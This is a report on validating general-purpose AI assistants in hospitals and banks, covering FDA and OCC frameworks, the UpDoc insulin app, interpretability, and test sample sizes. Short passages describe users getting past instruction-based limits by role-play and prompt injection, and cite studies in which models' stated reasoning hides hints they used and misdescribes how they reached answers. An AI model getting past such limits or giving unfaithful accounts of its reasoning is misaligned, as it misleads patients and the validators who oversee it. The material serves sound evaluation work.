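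Staff also find new uses. A nurse discovers that the assistant writes clear discharge instructions, and within a month most of the ward uses it for them. The software is unchanged, but a wrong instruction can now reach a patient with the hospital's name on it and a nurse's apparent approval. The nurse can start this new use just by typing a request, whereas moving a bank's credit model to a new product usually requires building data feeds and persuading people, which gives someone a chance to object.

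### Validating a bounded use

The main fix is to validate one bounded use of the model and make no claim about its other abilities. A bounded use has a stated task, stated users, and a list of permitted outputs and actions, and technical limits keep the system within them.

The FDA seems to favor this approach. Under the ideas in its discussion paper, a maker would test the final product as patients or clinicians will use it, not the foundation model alone. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, explained that the instructions, the documents the system looks up, the guardrails and the user interface can affect performance, so a foundation model's test results are unlikely to show that a device built on it is competent. This approach suits the hospital, which cannot inspect the model but controls its instructions and the chat window.

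Limits built into the software are much firmer than limits written into the model's instructions. The hospital can write "do not give dosing advice" into the assistant's instructions, and a current model will usually comply. The hospital can also build the software to take every dose from a fixed table and display text that a pharmacist has approved, so that no dose comes from the model. A validator can check the fixed table by reading it and the code, but has to test the written instruction against many of the things patients might type.

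### The UpDoc clearance

The best public example of a firm limit is an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. These patients often need their dose adjusted in small steps until their blood glucose reaches a target, and in ordinary care the next step may have to wait for an appointment. UpDoc, a company founded by Stanford researchers, built the app to manage these steps between visits. The FDA received the company's application on September 29, 2025, and cleared the app on December 23, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database entry for K253281.

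FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes an insulin dosing system with three parts. A clinician uses a web portal to set each patient's insulin type, starting and maximum doses, dose adjustment rule, glucose targets, and what to do about worrying readings or symptoms that aren't emergencies. The patient uses a phone app to record glucose, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing, speaking or using a connected glucose meter. A cloud application then computes the insulin instructions from the clinician's settings.

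That cloud application has two parts, a Conversation Service (also called the UpDoc Agent) and a Clinical Service. The FDA did not say which part does what, but the names suggest the Clinical Service computes the dose and the Conversation Service talks to the patient. The agency also authorized a plan for future changes, provided the dosing logic stays deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

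UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, known as the predicate. UpDoc's predicate was the d-Nav System, which also gives insulin instructions to people with type 2 diabetes under a clinician's plan. The FDA found that the two had the same intended use, users and settings. Apart from the change plan, the only difference it listed was which insulin products they support. The comparison does not include the conversation service, and the FDA classified UpDoc as a drug dose calculator.

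The FDA wrote "Not applicable" under both "Non-Clinical Performance" and "Clinical Studies", although UpDoc had submitted studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks safely. UpDoc also supplied software tests, a risk analysis and cybersecurity documents, at the level of detail the FDA expects for software that could seriously harm someone. But the agency cited no study of whether patients using the product did better or of how accurately the conversation service understood them.

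Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) describes a Stanford clinical trial, published in 2023, in which patients who used UpDoc's technology reached their best insulin dose sooner and controlled their glucose better than patients in standard care. The trial ended in December 2022, more than a year before UpDoc first publicly described a product using large language models, so it is weak evidence about how any such model performs.

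It is unclear whether the FDA reviewed a language model. The decision summary doesn't mention one, but UpDoc (2026) announced in June that it had clearance for the first software device to use "patient-facing large language models", and McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* connects the announcement to the December clearance. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A government spokesperson told it that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. The same article quotes UpDoc's chief executive praising the FDA's discussion paper.

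These statements could all be true if the FDA regards the dose calculator as the device and the conversation as a way of entering data, which would fit the comparison with d-Nav. UpDoc may instead have added the language model after the review. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearances, raises the possibility of a second clearance that the FDA had not yet published. The firm found no model, version or instructions named in the public FDA record, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

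Even so, the case shows how a firm limit makes validation easier. An engineer can feed thousands of glucose logs into the calculator and compare each dose with the clinician's rule, and the clinician's maximum limits the harm from a mistake. Neither safeguard depends on which language model handles the conversation, or on whether there is one. Steptoe, a law firm that accepts the company's description, wrote that UpDoc succeeded by "keeping the model away from the decisions", and expects later companies to give the model a slightly larger part in each decision.

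The conversation still affects safety, however. According to Innolitics, the risk shifts from inventing a dose to extracting and routing the right facts. Suppose the clinician's rule raises the dose when the morning reading is above 130. If the patient says "one-fourteen" and the conversation service records 140, the calculator applies the rule correctly to the wrong number and raises a dose that should have stayed the same, which could push the patient's glucose dangerously low. Testing the calculator alone would not catch this error. The service also has to recognize possible low glucose when a patient mentions feeling shaky and sweaty, because no safety protocol can begin until it does. The FDA's decision summary gives no error rate for spoken entries.

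UpDoc also soon described its product as doing more than the FDA had cleared it to do. The clearance covers insulin instructions for one group of patients. Six months later, UpDoc was describing a platform that adjusts medications, facilitates laboratory orders and coordinates with care teams. Some of those functions may not need clearance, but a hospital that bought the platform because of the clearance would have to work out which functions the FDA had reviewed.

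The hospital could borrow UpDoc's design for part of its assistant. When a patient asks about two medicines, the language model could pick out their names, the assistant could look up the interaction in a conventional database, and the patient could read text that a pharmacist wrote. Most other questions have no prewritten answer to look up. If a patient describes a strange feeling in one arm, the model has to write a response to that description.

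### The FDA's grid

A bounded product can still contain functions with very different risks, and the FDA's discussion paper includes a grid for comparing them. One axis shows what a function does and how independently it acts. It has four positions:

1. Informational and non-directive, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke.
2. Informational and action-directing, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
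3. Action-taking under a clinician's supervision.
4. Action-taking and fully autonomous.

The other axis shows how badly someone could be hurt by relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even when the software has the same degree of independence. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives more of the agency's examples. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting long-acting insulin or on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high, even though the software only provides information.

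The FDA's grid resembles IMDRF's table of four categories, but it also covers software that acts alone, and it applies to each function separately. Lenz likens the grid to ISO 14971, the standard for managing device risk, in which engineers weigh the probability of harm against its severity. The comparison is imperfect because a function's independence affects whether someone is likely to catch an error before it does harm, but not how often errors occur, and the probability of harm depends on both. A drafting tool that is wrong one time in five may hurt more people than an autonomous function that is wrong one time in a million. The grid can help a validator decide how much evidence to ask for, but the function must be tested to find out how often it fails.

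A function's place can also depend on who uses it. Patients may be less able than clinicians to notice a bad answer, so the FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), this seems consistent with the independent-review condition in the exemption for decision support. The same concern applies, to a lesser degree, to generalists who use a tool in a specialist's field. Measurements are another special case because a reading from a signal-processing function doesn't direct any action, but the user often can't check it.

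Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA did not specify what evidence it would expect for each region of the grid, or how the grid relates to its three existing device classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but objects that makers and reviewers have no consistent way to place a product on them. The Chamber also fears that small differences in placement could bring large differences in regulation, which would lead companies to design products around the boundaries rather than the risk.

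The Chamber's complaint about consistency is fair, even though it represents companies that would bear the cost of regulation. In the conversation about the blood pressure tablet, two careful reviewers could easily disagree about which reply first directed the patient to act. The Chamber's worry about boundaries also has some support. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive said that most generative AI tools now on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with many companies concentrating on administrative work until the rules are clearer.

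The Chamber also argues that a function is not riskier merely because a patient uses it, and that the FDA should ask what safeguards stand between the output and a clinical decision. A tool that prepares questions for next month's appointment is safer than one that tells a patient to change a dose tonight. For the hospital's assistant, the Chamber's test and the FDA's concern about patients lead to much the same result, because the patient reads the answer at home and nobody reviews it first.

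Makers can also lower a function's place on the grid by excluding patients. Limbic offers talking therapy through an AI voice agent, supervised by clinicians who receive safety alerts. Its many exclusions include people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders. Innolitics would rate the product as supervised action with limited consequences, and thinks the consequences might be moderate without the exclusions. That rating depends on the exclusions working, but a patient who had no suicidal thoughts on joining may develop them during treatment.

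### Permitted use at a bank

The OCC takes a similar position in its November framework for bank examiners, which begins with the actions a system may take and classifies uses by criteria that resemble the FDA's two axes. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the section on permitted use, a bank may record what a system is and is not for, who or what may invoke it, which data it may reach, what actions it may take, and when a person must review or suspend it. In assessing risk, the bank may also consider whether an action is reversible and how broad the system's permissions are.

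The hospital could adapt this record for its assistant:

- For: explaining medicines and common symptoms, and telling patients how soon to seek care.
- Not for: diagnosing, changing a dose, or advising on a child whose age the parent has not given.
- Users: registered patients and their carers. Ward staff have no login.
- Data: approved leaflets and a drug interaction database, but no patient records.
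- Actions: showing a phone number or passing the conversation to a nurse.
- Suspension: when the assistant gives anyone a dose, or when the developer releases a version that the hospital has not tested.

Unlike "helpful with health questions", nearly every line of this specification gives the validator something to test. The validator can ask the assistant to change a dose, pose as a parent who leaves out a child's age, or try to log in as a ward nurse.

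The OCC claims that a simple payment agent may be riskier than a sophisticated drafting tool, and an example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the agent pays 2,000 supplier invoices a day, averaging $5,000 each, and a flaw in its rules makes it pay 0.5% of them twice. That is 10 duplicate payments, or $50,000 a day, until someone notices. The drafting tool writes 200 letters a day and makes a serious mistake in 5% of them, so it also makes 10 errors. If the staff who read the drafts catch nine, one bad letter goes out. The agent's error rate is a tenth of the drafting tool's, but its errors are likely to cost far more because nobody checks its payments before they are made.

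The comparison depends heavily on how many mistakes those readers catch. If they grow used to good drafts and catch only two mistakes in ten, eight bad letters go out each day, and a letter that misstates the terms of a mortgage could cost more than a duplicate payment. The agent is also easier to fix. A validator can read all its rules, test it on duplicate invoices and add a check that blocks them, which may make it the safer of the two. The OCC's claim is therefore right about the risk before controls, when the bank decides how much scrutiny each system deserves. Sophistication matters when the bank adds controls, because a validator can't read a language model's rules in the same way.

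### The hospital assistant on the grid

A validator might place three of the assistant's functions like this:

| Function | Activity | Harm from a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining what a statin is for | Informational, non-directive | Limited: the patient misunderstands the medicine |
| Saying whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood pressure tablet | Informational, action-directing | Moderate: some combinations can damage the kidneys |
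| Telling a patient with a tight chest how soon to seek care | Informational, action-directing | Severe: the patient may stay at home with a heart attack |

All three functions only provide information, so a validator who looked only at the activity axis would underrate the risk of the advice about chest pain. The ibuprofen row is debatable because the harm could be severe for someone with kidney disease, which the assistant may not know about. The validator could rate that function by the plausible patient it could harm most, or require the assistant to ask about kidney disease before answering.

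In the last function, the assistant can also err by sending too many patients to the emergency department or too few. If it tells every patient who mentions their chest to go there, it will miss few heart attacks. But it will frighten people with pulled muscles, crowd the department, and teach patients to ignore its warnings. The FDA is considering both errors, and the validator would need a separate limit for each.

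Patients reach all the functions in the table through one chat window. The patient who asked when to take a statin, and mentioned a tight chest in passing, appears to be using the function in the top row but urgently needs the one in the bottom row, and the system has to recognize this. If the assistant has a component that sorts messages by topic, that component needs the standard of evidence required for the most dangerous function it can route to, even though it writes nothing the patient sees.

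Suppose the hospital later lets the assistant renew prescriptions. The assistant would then be taking action, and its place on the grid would depend on the pharmacist's role. Morrison Foerster explained the OCC's distinction between a human *in* the loop, who approves each output before anyone uses it, and a human *on* the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene. A pharmacist who approves every renewal is formally in the loop. But if the assistant sends 300 renewals an hour, the pharmacist has 12 seconds to review each one, and the hospital should probably rate the function as closer to autonomous.

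### What bounding costs

The most obvious drawback of limiting the assistant is that it becomes less useful. The hospital chose a general purpose model because patients ask about anything, in any words, and each new limit leaves more of their questions unanswered. With enough limits, the assistant would only search for leaflets. That would be easy to validate, but patients would have little reason to use it.

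Limits also block questions the hospital would want the assistant to answer. A parent who asks how much acetaminophen to give a four-year-old may want only the dose printed on the bottle. If the assistant refuses because the hospital has forbidden dosing advice, the parent may ask a general chatbot, which lacks the hospital's limits and pharmacists. Innolitics reported that the FDA's proposed test of whether a device stays within its scope would count excessive refusal as a failure.

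People already take serious medical questions to products that no regulator has reviewed for that use. As Steptoe noted, the FDA has authorized no AI device for mental health, while OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. Nobody knows how many of them would use a regulated product if one existed. Still, a validator who counts only the harm done within the limits a hospital sets on a system's use will miss what happens to patients whose needs fall outside those limits.

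Users can also talk their way past limits that exist only as instructions, as Weissman and colleagues did with the older GPT-4 by posing as a desperate intern. The FDA's proposed scope test would cover emotional manipulation, gradual drift over a long conversation, and prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the model reads. Most patients who get past a limit will do so without attacking the system, as when a worried parent asks again in different words. If each attempt had a 2% chance of getting the assistant to give a dose, and the attempts were independent, a parent who tried ten times would succeed about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰), while a validator who tried each question once would report 2%.

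The hospital can avoid that problem for doses by keeping them in a table that the model cannot alter. The pharmacist could add the common children's doses to the table so that the parent gets an answer. Advice about urgency is harder to confine this way because no table lists all the ways a person might describe a heart attack.

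## Judging the design of a model someone else built

Limits on use reduce the harm a model can do, but they don't show whether the model is well made. Bank validators judge that in the conceptual soundness review, which covers design, assumptions and data. In this review, they can find serious faults in a credit scorecard before any borrower has defaulted.

### Reading a scorecard

A scorecard adds up points for facts about a loan applicant, and a higher total means a safer loan. Suppose a bank scales its scorecard so that every 20 points doubles the odds of repayment, and these are three of its variables:

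| Variable | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | None: 60. One: 35. Two or more: 10 |
| Card balances as a share of credit limits | Under 30%: 40. 30% to 70%: 25. Over 70%: 35 |
| Years at current address | Under two: 15. Two or more: 25 |

The reviewer first checks whether each variable moves the score in the expected direction. Missed payments lower it, as expected. But an applicant who has used more than 70% of their credit gets ten points more than one in the middle band, which multiplies the estimated odds of repayment by about 1.4 (2^(10/20)). Nobody at the bank can explain why people close to their credit limits should be safer borrowers. The reviewer asks where the data came from and learns that it covers only approved applicants. Loan officers had approved heavily indebted people only if they had large savings. The extra points reflect those savings, which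 the scorecard doesn't include.

Next the reviewer traces the missed-payments field to its source and finds that the bank updated it a year after each loan began. The field therefore includes missed payments on the loan itself, which is nearly what the scorecard is meant to predict. The scorecard will look excellent on the development data and do worse with new applicants. The reviewer also questions the scorecard's assumptions, such as that online applicants will behave like those who used to visit a branch.

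The reviewer can say exactly where these faults are, so the bank can fix them. The reviewer can do this because the variables can be listed, each has one meaning, and each is scored the same way for every applicant.

### The same review of the hospital's assistant

The foundation model behind the hospital's assistant has no list of variables. It turns a patient's message into tokens and processes them with billions of weights, which are numbers set during training. No single weight represents kidney disease, and the developer doesn't let the hospital see the weights.

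The validator can still check the direction of some effects from outside. One test is to ask whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood pressure tablet, then add "I have kidney disease" and see whether the answer becomes more cautious. This is the sensitivity analysis that bank regulators recommended in SR 11-7 for models whose code is secret, but it reveals less about a general purpose model. In a credit scorecard, two missed payments lower every applicant's score by the same number of points, whereas the effect of mentioning kidney disease may depend on where in the message the patient mentions it, in which language, and what else they ask. A hundred successful pairs of questions are therefore good evidence only about very similar messages.

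The origin and handling of training data are even harder to judge. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI-enabled devices document how they collected, cleaned, labeled and stored their data, and whether the data represents the intended patients (Faegre Drinker, *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*). The hospital could not document this for someone else's training data. DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the draft did not directly address third-party foundation models or the practical limits on disclosing where data came from.

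The model's main assumptions also reflect purposes other than the hospital's. Developers typically train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then adjust it to produce answers that people or other models rate highly. The hospital assumes that highly rated answers are also safe for a patient alone at home. The developer had no particular reason to examine that assumption, whereas the scorecard's builders at least started from the question the bank needed answered.

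The hospital can review its own part of the design in the ordinary way. It wrote the instructions, chose the leaflets and decided when the assistant should pass a conversation to a nurse. SR 26-2, from the Federal Reserve and other agencies, asks banks to document, justify and evaluate any changes they make to a vendor's model, and a hospital could do the same. A reviewer might find an outdated leaflet, or notice that an instruction to keep answers short conflicts with one to ask about kidney disease first.

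### Comparing the model with others

SR 26-2 accepts that reviewing a model's theory isn't always practical, and for some models it suggests "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" instead. It also acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but still expects the bank or an outside party to validate the model. Sound practice under SR 26-2 includes understanding a vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance. It doesn't explain how a bank can understand data it has never seen. SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, but a validator who wanted to apply the guidance anyway would start with interpretability measures and benchmarking.

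Comparing models works best when they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard's questions, they found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

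Suppose, using partly invented numbers, that the hospital's assistant and a rival model each get 50 of 1,000 medicine questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only two or three questions, and comparing their answers would expose nearly all of the assistant's mistakes. But suppose both are wrong on 30 questions and give the same wrong answer to 60% of those. The comparison then misses 18 of the assistant's errors and exposes the other 32. It is still useful, but the validator might wrongly take agreement as confirmation.

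For drug interactions, the hospital could check the assistant's answers against a conventional database that pharmacists maintain, which is less likely to share a language model's mistakes. No such database exists for most questions about symptoms. Such comparisons can show that an answer is suspect, but not how the assistant reached it.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model's internal calculations produce its output. For a credit model, a common method divides one applicant's score among the variables, which might show that missed payments account for most of a rejection. A language model needs a different approach because its parts aren't labeled the way a credit model's variables are.

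In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced calculations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the model using "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable idea, and mapped which features contributed to an answer. Then they suppressed or strengthened features in the original model to see whether the answer changed as they expected from the map.

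In one of their cases, the researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, headache and abnormal liver tests, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. The researchers found active features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the prompt never named it. When they suppressed those features, the suggestion changed. This is evidence about conceptual soundness because it shows the model reaching a sensible answer through a medically relevant intermediate step.

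However, the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those maps captured only part of the calculation. Each map also explains only one answer to one prompt, so a validator who sees the preeclampsia map learns little about how the model handles a question about a tight chest. By contrast, a reviewer can read a row of points on a scorecard and learn how it treats every applicant in that row.

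The hospital couldn't do interpretability work itself because that requires the model's weights, which it doesn't have. It could ask the developer to study the assistant's most dangerous function, or it could build the assistant on a model whose weights anyone can download and hire a specialist to study it. The specialist could then inspect the model's calculations, but the training data would often still be secret. Either way, interpretability is probably most useful for investigating a failure that ordinary testing has already found.

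### Whether the model's own reasons are evidence

Asking the model why it gave an answer takes much less work. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, regulators say that explaining how a device reaches its output is valuable when that information is "available and easily understood". A language model's explanation is nearly always easy to understand, but it may not describe how the model reached the answer.

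Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path in the model estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested written reasoning more directly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so a validator shouldn't treat detail as a sign of honesty.

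The evidence is more encouraging for hard problems. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. When METR made the hints so complex that the models needed several steps to use them, the written reasoning nearly always showed that the models had used them. A validator could therefore put more trust in the written reasoning for a long dose calculation than in the reasons given for a quick judgment that a symptom is harmless. All these studies used older models, so the percentages may not apply to the hospital's model.

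Stated reasoning is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If the assistant's reasoning treats a patient's kidney disease as irrelevant to ibuprofen, the validator has found a problem worth pursuing, whatever the final answer was. The validator learns little from reasoning that looks flawless. The hospital may also not see all of the reasoning, since some developers show customers only a summary.

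### System cards and contracts

Developers publish some information about their models, usually in a system card or model card, which describes a model's tests, limitations and safeguards. A validator can learn from a card which risks the developer looked for. But *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers' disclosures, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index also added new indicators and companies, so the fall doesn't show that every developer became more secretive. Companies disclosed least about training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use their models and with what effects. They commonly published evaluations of capabilities and risks, but gave limited information about their methods, and outsiders could seldom reproduce the results.

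A hospital can try to get more through its contract. Hall Render advises companies to review their terms on transparency, versions, audit rights, update notices, service commitments, incident response and contingency plans. These terms are worth having, especially for handling updates, but an audit right cannot produce records the developer never kept. A single hospital may also lack the bargaining power to get one. Covington's *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* (2025), written for drug companies, warns that a developer may find it technically or commercially infeasible to give a customer enough access.

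### The FDA's master file idea

In its August discussion paper, the FDA asks whether developers might disclose more about their models if only the agency could read the information. A developer could voluntarily submit a Foundation Model Device Master File, which the FDA would keep confidential. With the developer's permission, a company building a medical device on the model could then refer to the file in its own application.

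The FDA has long accepted such files from suppliers. They can cover a factory's procedures, the formula for an alloy or plastic, packaging, sterilization, or study data, according to an archived FDA page. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive compared the proposal to the way a gel capsule maker can show its recipe to the FDA while keeping it from drug companies. Innolitics reports that FDA staff already suggested the existing program in 2024 for an AI model used as a component of another company's device.

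The comparison with capsules or plastic helps explain what a file could and could not establish. A plastic has properties, such as its melting point, that a supplier can measure once and that stay much the same in every product. A foundation model can behave differently in each product built on it. The FDA would therefore not authorize a model for any medical use on the strength of its file, and the device maker would still have to show that the finished product is safe and effective. If the hospital's assistant needed FDA authorization, the file might help as follows:

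| In the file | What an FDA reviewer could learn | What the hospital would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Training data provenance | Whether the developer used medical texts, and how recent they were | That the assistant's answers match current guidelines |
| Known failures in healthcare | Whether the model tends to reassure people too readily | That the hospital's instructions and safeguards correct this |
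| Results for subgroups | Whether the model does worse in some languages | That it works for the hospital's own patients |
| Update commitments | Whether the developer promises notice of changes | That the assistant still works after a change |

The proposed contents also include the model's architecture, supported uses, guardrails, and whether the developer keeps logs that others can audit. Wilson Sonsini expects this to make review more efficient, because reviewers could consult one consistent set of facts instead of asking every device company for information it may not have.

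The hospital's own validator might never read the file. Secrecy could make a developer willing to submit it, but also keeps it from the people who decide whether to deploy the product. The file would not help a bank, or a hospital whose assistant turned out not to be a medical device, since neither would have an FDA application to attach it to. The regulator could learn considerably more from the file, but most validators would know no more than they do now.

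Developers may not file at all. The FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Medical devices are probably a small part of a large developer's business. A file would take work to write and keep current, would reveal trade secrets to someone else, and might record weaknesses that the developer would rather not document. Innolitics argues, however, that developers could use disclosure to stand out, since it would make their customers' products easier to clear. That seems most plausible for a developer that badly wants medical customers or whose rival has already filed. Congress could instead make disclosure compulsory. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a House bill, would require federal officials to set transparency requirements within a year of enactment.

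### Independence when the developer holds the evidence

Even with better disclosure, the developer would still choose the tests, run them and decide what to report. A validator who mostly summarizes the developer's system card doesn't provide the effective challenge that bank regulators ask for, no matter how independent the validator is.

The FDA is considering a larger role for qualified third parties. According to Wilson Sonsini, they might keep test data that developers can't see, run parts of an assessment, or judge answers. The agency cites its program for accrediting testing laboratories as a possible precedent. Innolitics reports that the people scoring a device's answers would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. Independent scoring would make the test results more trustworthy, but a laboratory that sees only the answers can't review the model's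 design any better than the hospital can.

Effective challenge also requires enough influence to force changes. If a bank's validator finds the reversed points for card balances, the bank can rebuild the scorecard. If the hospital's validator finds that the foundation model is too reassuring about chest pain, the hospital can ask the developer to fix the model but can't force the developer to do it. The hospital can rewrite its own instructions to the model, send conversations about chest pain to a nurse, or stop using the model. The validator's influence therefore depends on whether the hospital is willing to give up the product.

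There is little public evidence on how bank validators handle these problems. *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, April 2026) described American banks as racing to understand the risks of these multi-purpose systems. The best figures are two years old and come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. In it, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. Firms attributed their incomplete understanding largely to models from third parties, which supplied a third of all uses of AI, up from 17% in 2022. Firms were rating their own understanding, so they may understand less than the figures suggest.

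### When many organizations rely on one model

In the same survey, the three most commonly named model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers firms named, and the top three cloud companies accounted for 73% of cloud providers. With supply this concentrated, a fault in a popular model could affect many firms at once.

Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different model, and each model has a 1% chance per year of developing a serious fault that nobody notices at first. If the faults are independent, about one hospital a year will have a problem. If all 100 hospitals use the same model, they will all have the fault together about once a century. Each hospital has the same average number of faults either way, and a validator at any one of them would calculate a 1% risk in both cases. But the shared fault is harder to contain, because there is no unaffected hospital to take over the work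 or notice that its own model gives different answers.

Sharing a model also has a benefit, since one good investigation can help everyone who uses it. The University of Michigan's study of Epic's sepsis model helped hundreds of hospitals that had never tested the model themselves. The benefit is smaller for a foundation model because each hospital adds its own instructions and documents, but a hospital that finds a dangerous weakness could still warn the others.

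In SR 26-2, the agencies ask each bank to consider the aggregate risk from its own models, including their reliance on common data, assumptions or methods. Nobody following the guidance would therefore add up the risk across banks. Assessing aggregate risk is difficult even within one organization, because products from two vendors may run on the same foundation model. The validator should ask each vendor which model it uses and record the answer in the organization's inventory. If the hospital's nurses use triage software built on the same model as the patient assistant, a nurse who takes over a conversation about chest pain may get the same wrong advice from the software.

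## Choosing test cases when the inputs are open-ended

The hospital can't inspect the model behind its assistant, so it has to learn most of what it needs by asking the assistant questions and judging the answers. The conclusions it can draw depend on which questions it asks.

A test result supports a claim about future performance only when the test cases come from the same population as future cases and include each kind of case about as often as it will occur in use. The Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model met that condition by including every eligible admission. If a validator makes up 300 questions, the results support claims only about performance on questions like those.

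Before launch, a hospital has no set of real questions to sample from, because patients have not yet written them and will keep inventing new uses for years. This is a bigger obstacle than the number of possible questions. The FDA told its advisers in 2024 that testing every conceivable input to a generative device would be unreasonable, and DHInsights reports that the agency repeated the point in its August discussion paper, but nobody tests every possible input to a narrow model either. A pollster can learn a lot about millions of voters from a random sample of a thousand, because the voters already exist and the pollster has some way to select them at random.

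The assistant also influences what patients write. A patient's second message responds to the assistant's first answer, so a new model or a new instruction changes the later messages. A patient who gets a good answer about a tablet may return to ask about a rash, while one who gets a useless answer may not return. Epic's model had far less influence over the blood tests it received.

### How many clean cases a claim needs

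Assume for the moment that the hospital does have a random sample of *n* conversations, and that clinicians find no dangerous answer in any of them. The true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If conversations fail independently, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

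| Claim, with 95% confidence | Clean cases needed | Failures it allows per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 |

If an assistant passes all 300 cases in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A single failure raises that bound to about 1.6%, and even an assistant that fails once in 1,000 conversations has a 26% chance of failing at least once in a 300-case test. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 cases without a failure. If a clinician needs five minutes to judge each conversation, reviewing them all would take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

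The assistant can also work badly for one group of patients even when the overall rate is low. Ten tasks, five languages and four patient groups make 200 combinations, and showing a rate below 1% in each takes 60,000 clean cases. The hospital could use fewer if it assumed that the combinations resemble one another, so that good answers in English counted as partial evidence about Spanish. But the hospital is testing partly to find out whether the assistant works as well in Spanish.

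The formula also requires independent cases, which are easy to overcount. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, with 960 prompts and reported that it recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies (summarized in epocrates, *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, 2026). *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) traces that figure to 33 of 64 responses. Those responses were to variations on four written cases, which covered only asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The result is a serious warning about those two conditions, but it is weak evidence of how often the tool mishandles emergencies in general.

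The FDA has not decided how large a test should be. Lenz expects sample size and statistical analysis to be the hard part of the clinical tests in the August paper. He notes that the agency asks for advice on both.

### How the mix of uses changes the result

Suppose the hospital knows exactly how often the assistant fails on two tasks. The assistant gives a dangerous answer to 1% of questions about medicines and 20% of questions about how urgent a symptom is. Its overall failure rate on the two tasks then depends on how often patients ask each kind of question.

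| | Medicine questions (1% fail) | Urgency questions (20% fail) | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 95% of use | 5% of use | 0.95% + 1.00% = 1.95% |
| Six months later | 70% of use | 30% of use | 0.70% + 6.00% = 6.70% |

The failure rate has more than tripled without any change to the software. The hospital might cause such a shift by putting a "check your symptoms" button on its home page, and a bad flu season could do the same. Narrow models have a similar problem, since the share of sepsis alerts that are correct falls when fewer patients have sepsis, but prevalence is a single number that a hospital can look up.

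A validator who knows the rate for each task can recalculate the overall rate whenever the mix changes, which is a good reason to report results by task and publish the assumed mix beside any overall figure. Recalculating doesn't help with a new use that nobody tested. If 10% of conversations are now requests to explain a laboratory report, the overall rate could be anywhere from slightly better than before to about ten points worse.

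### Small changes in the question

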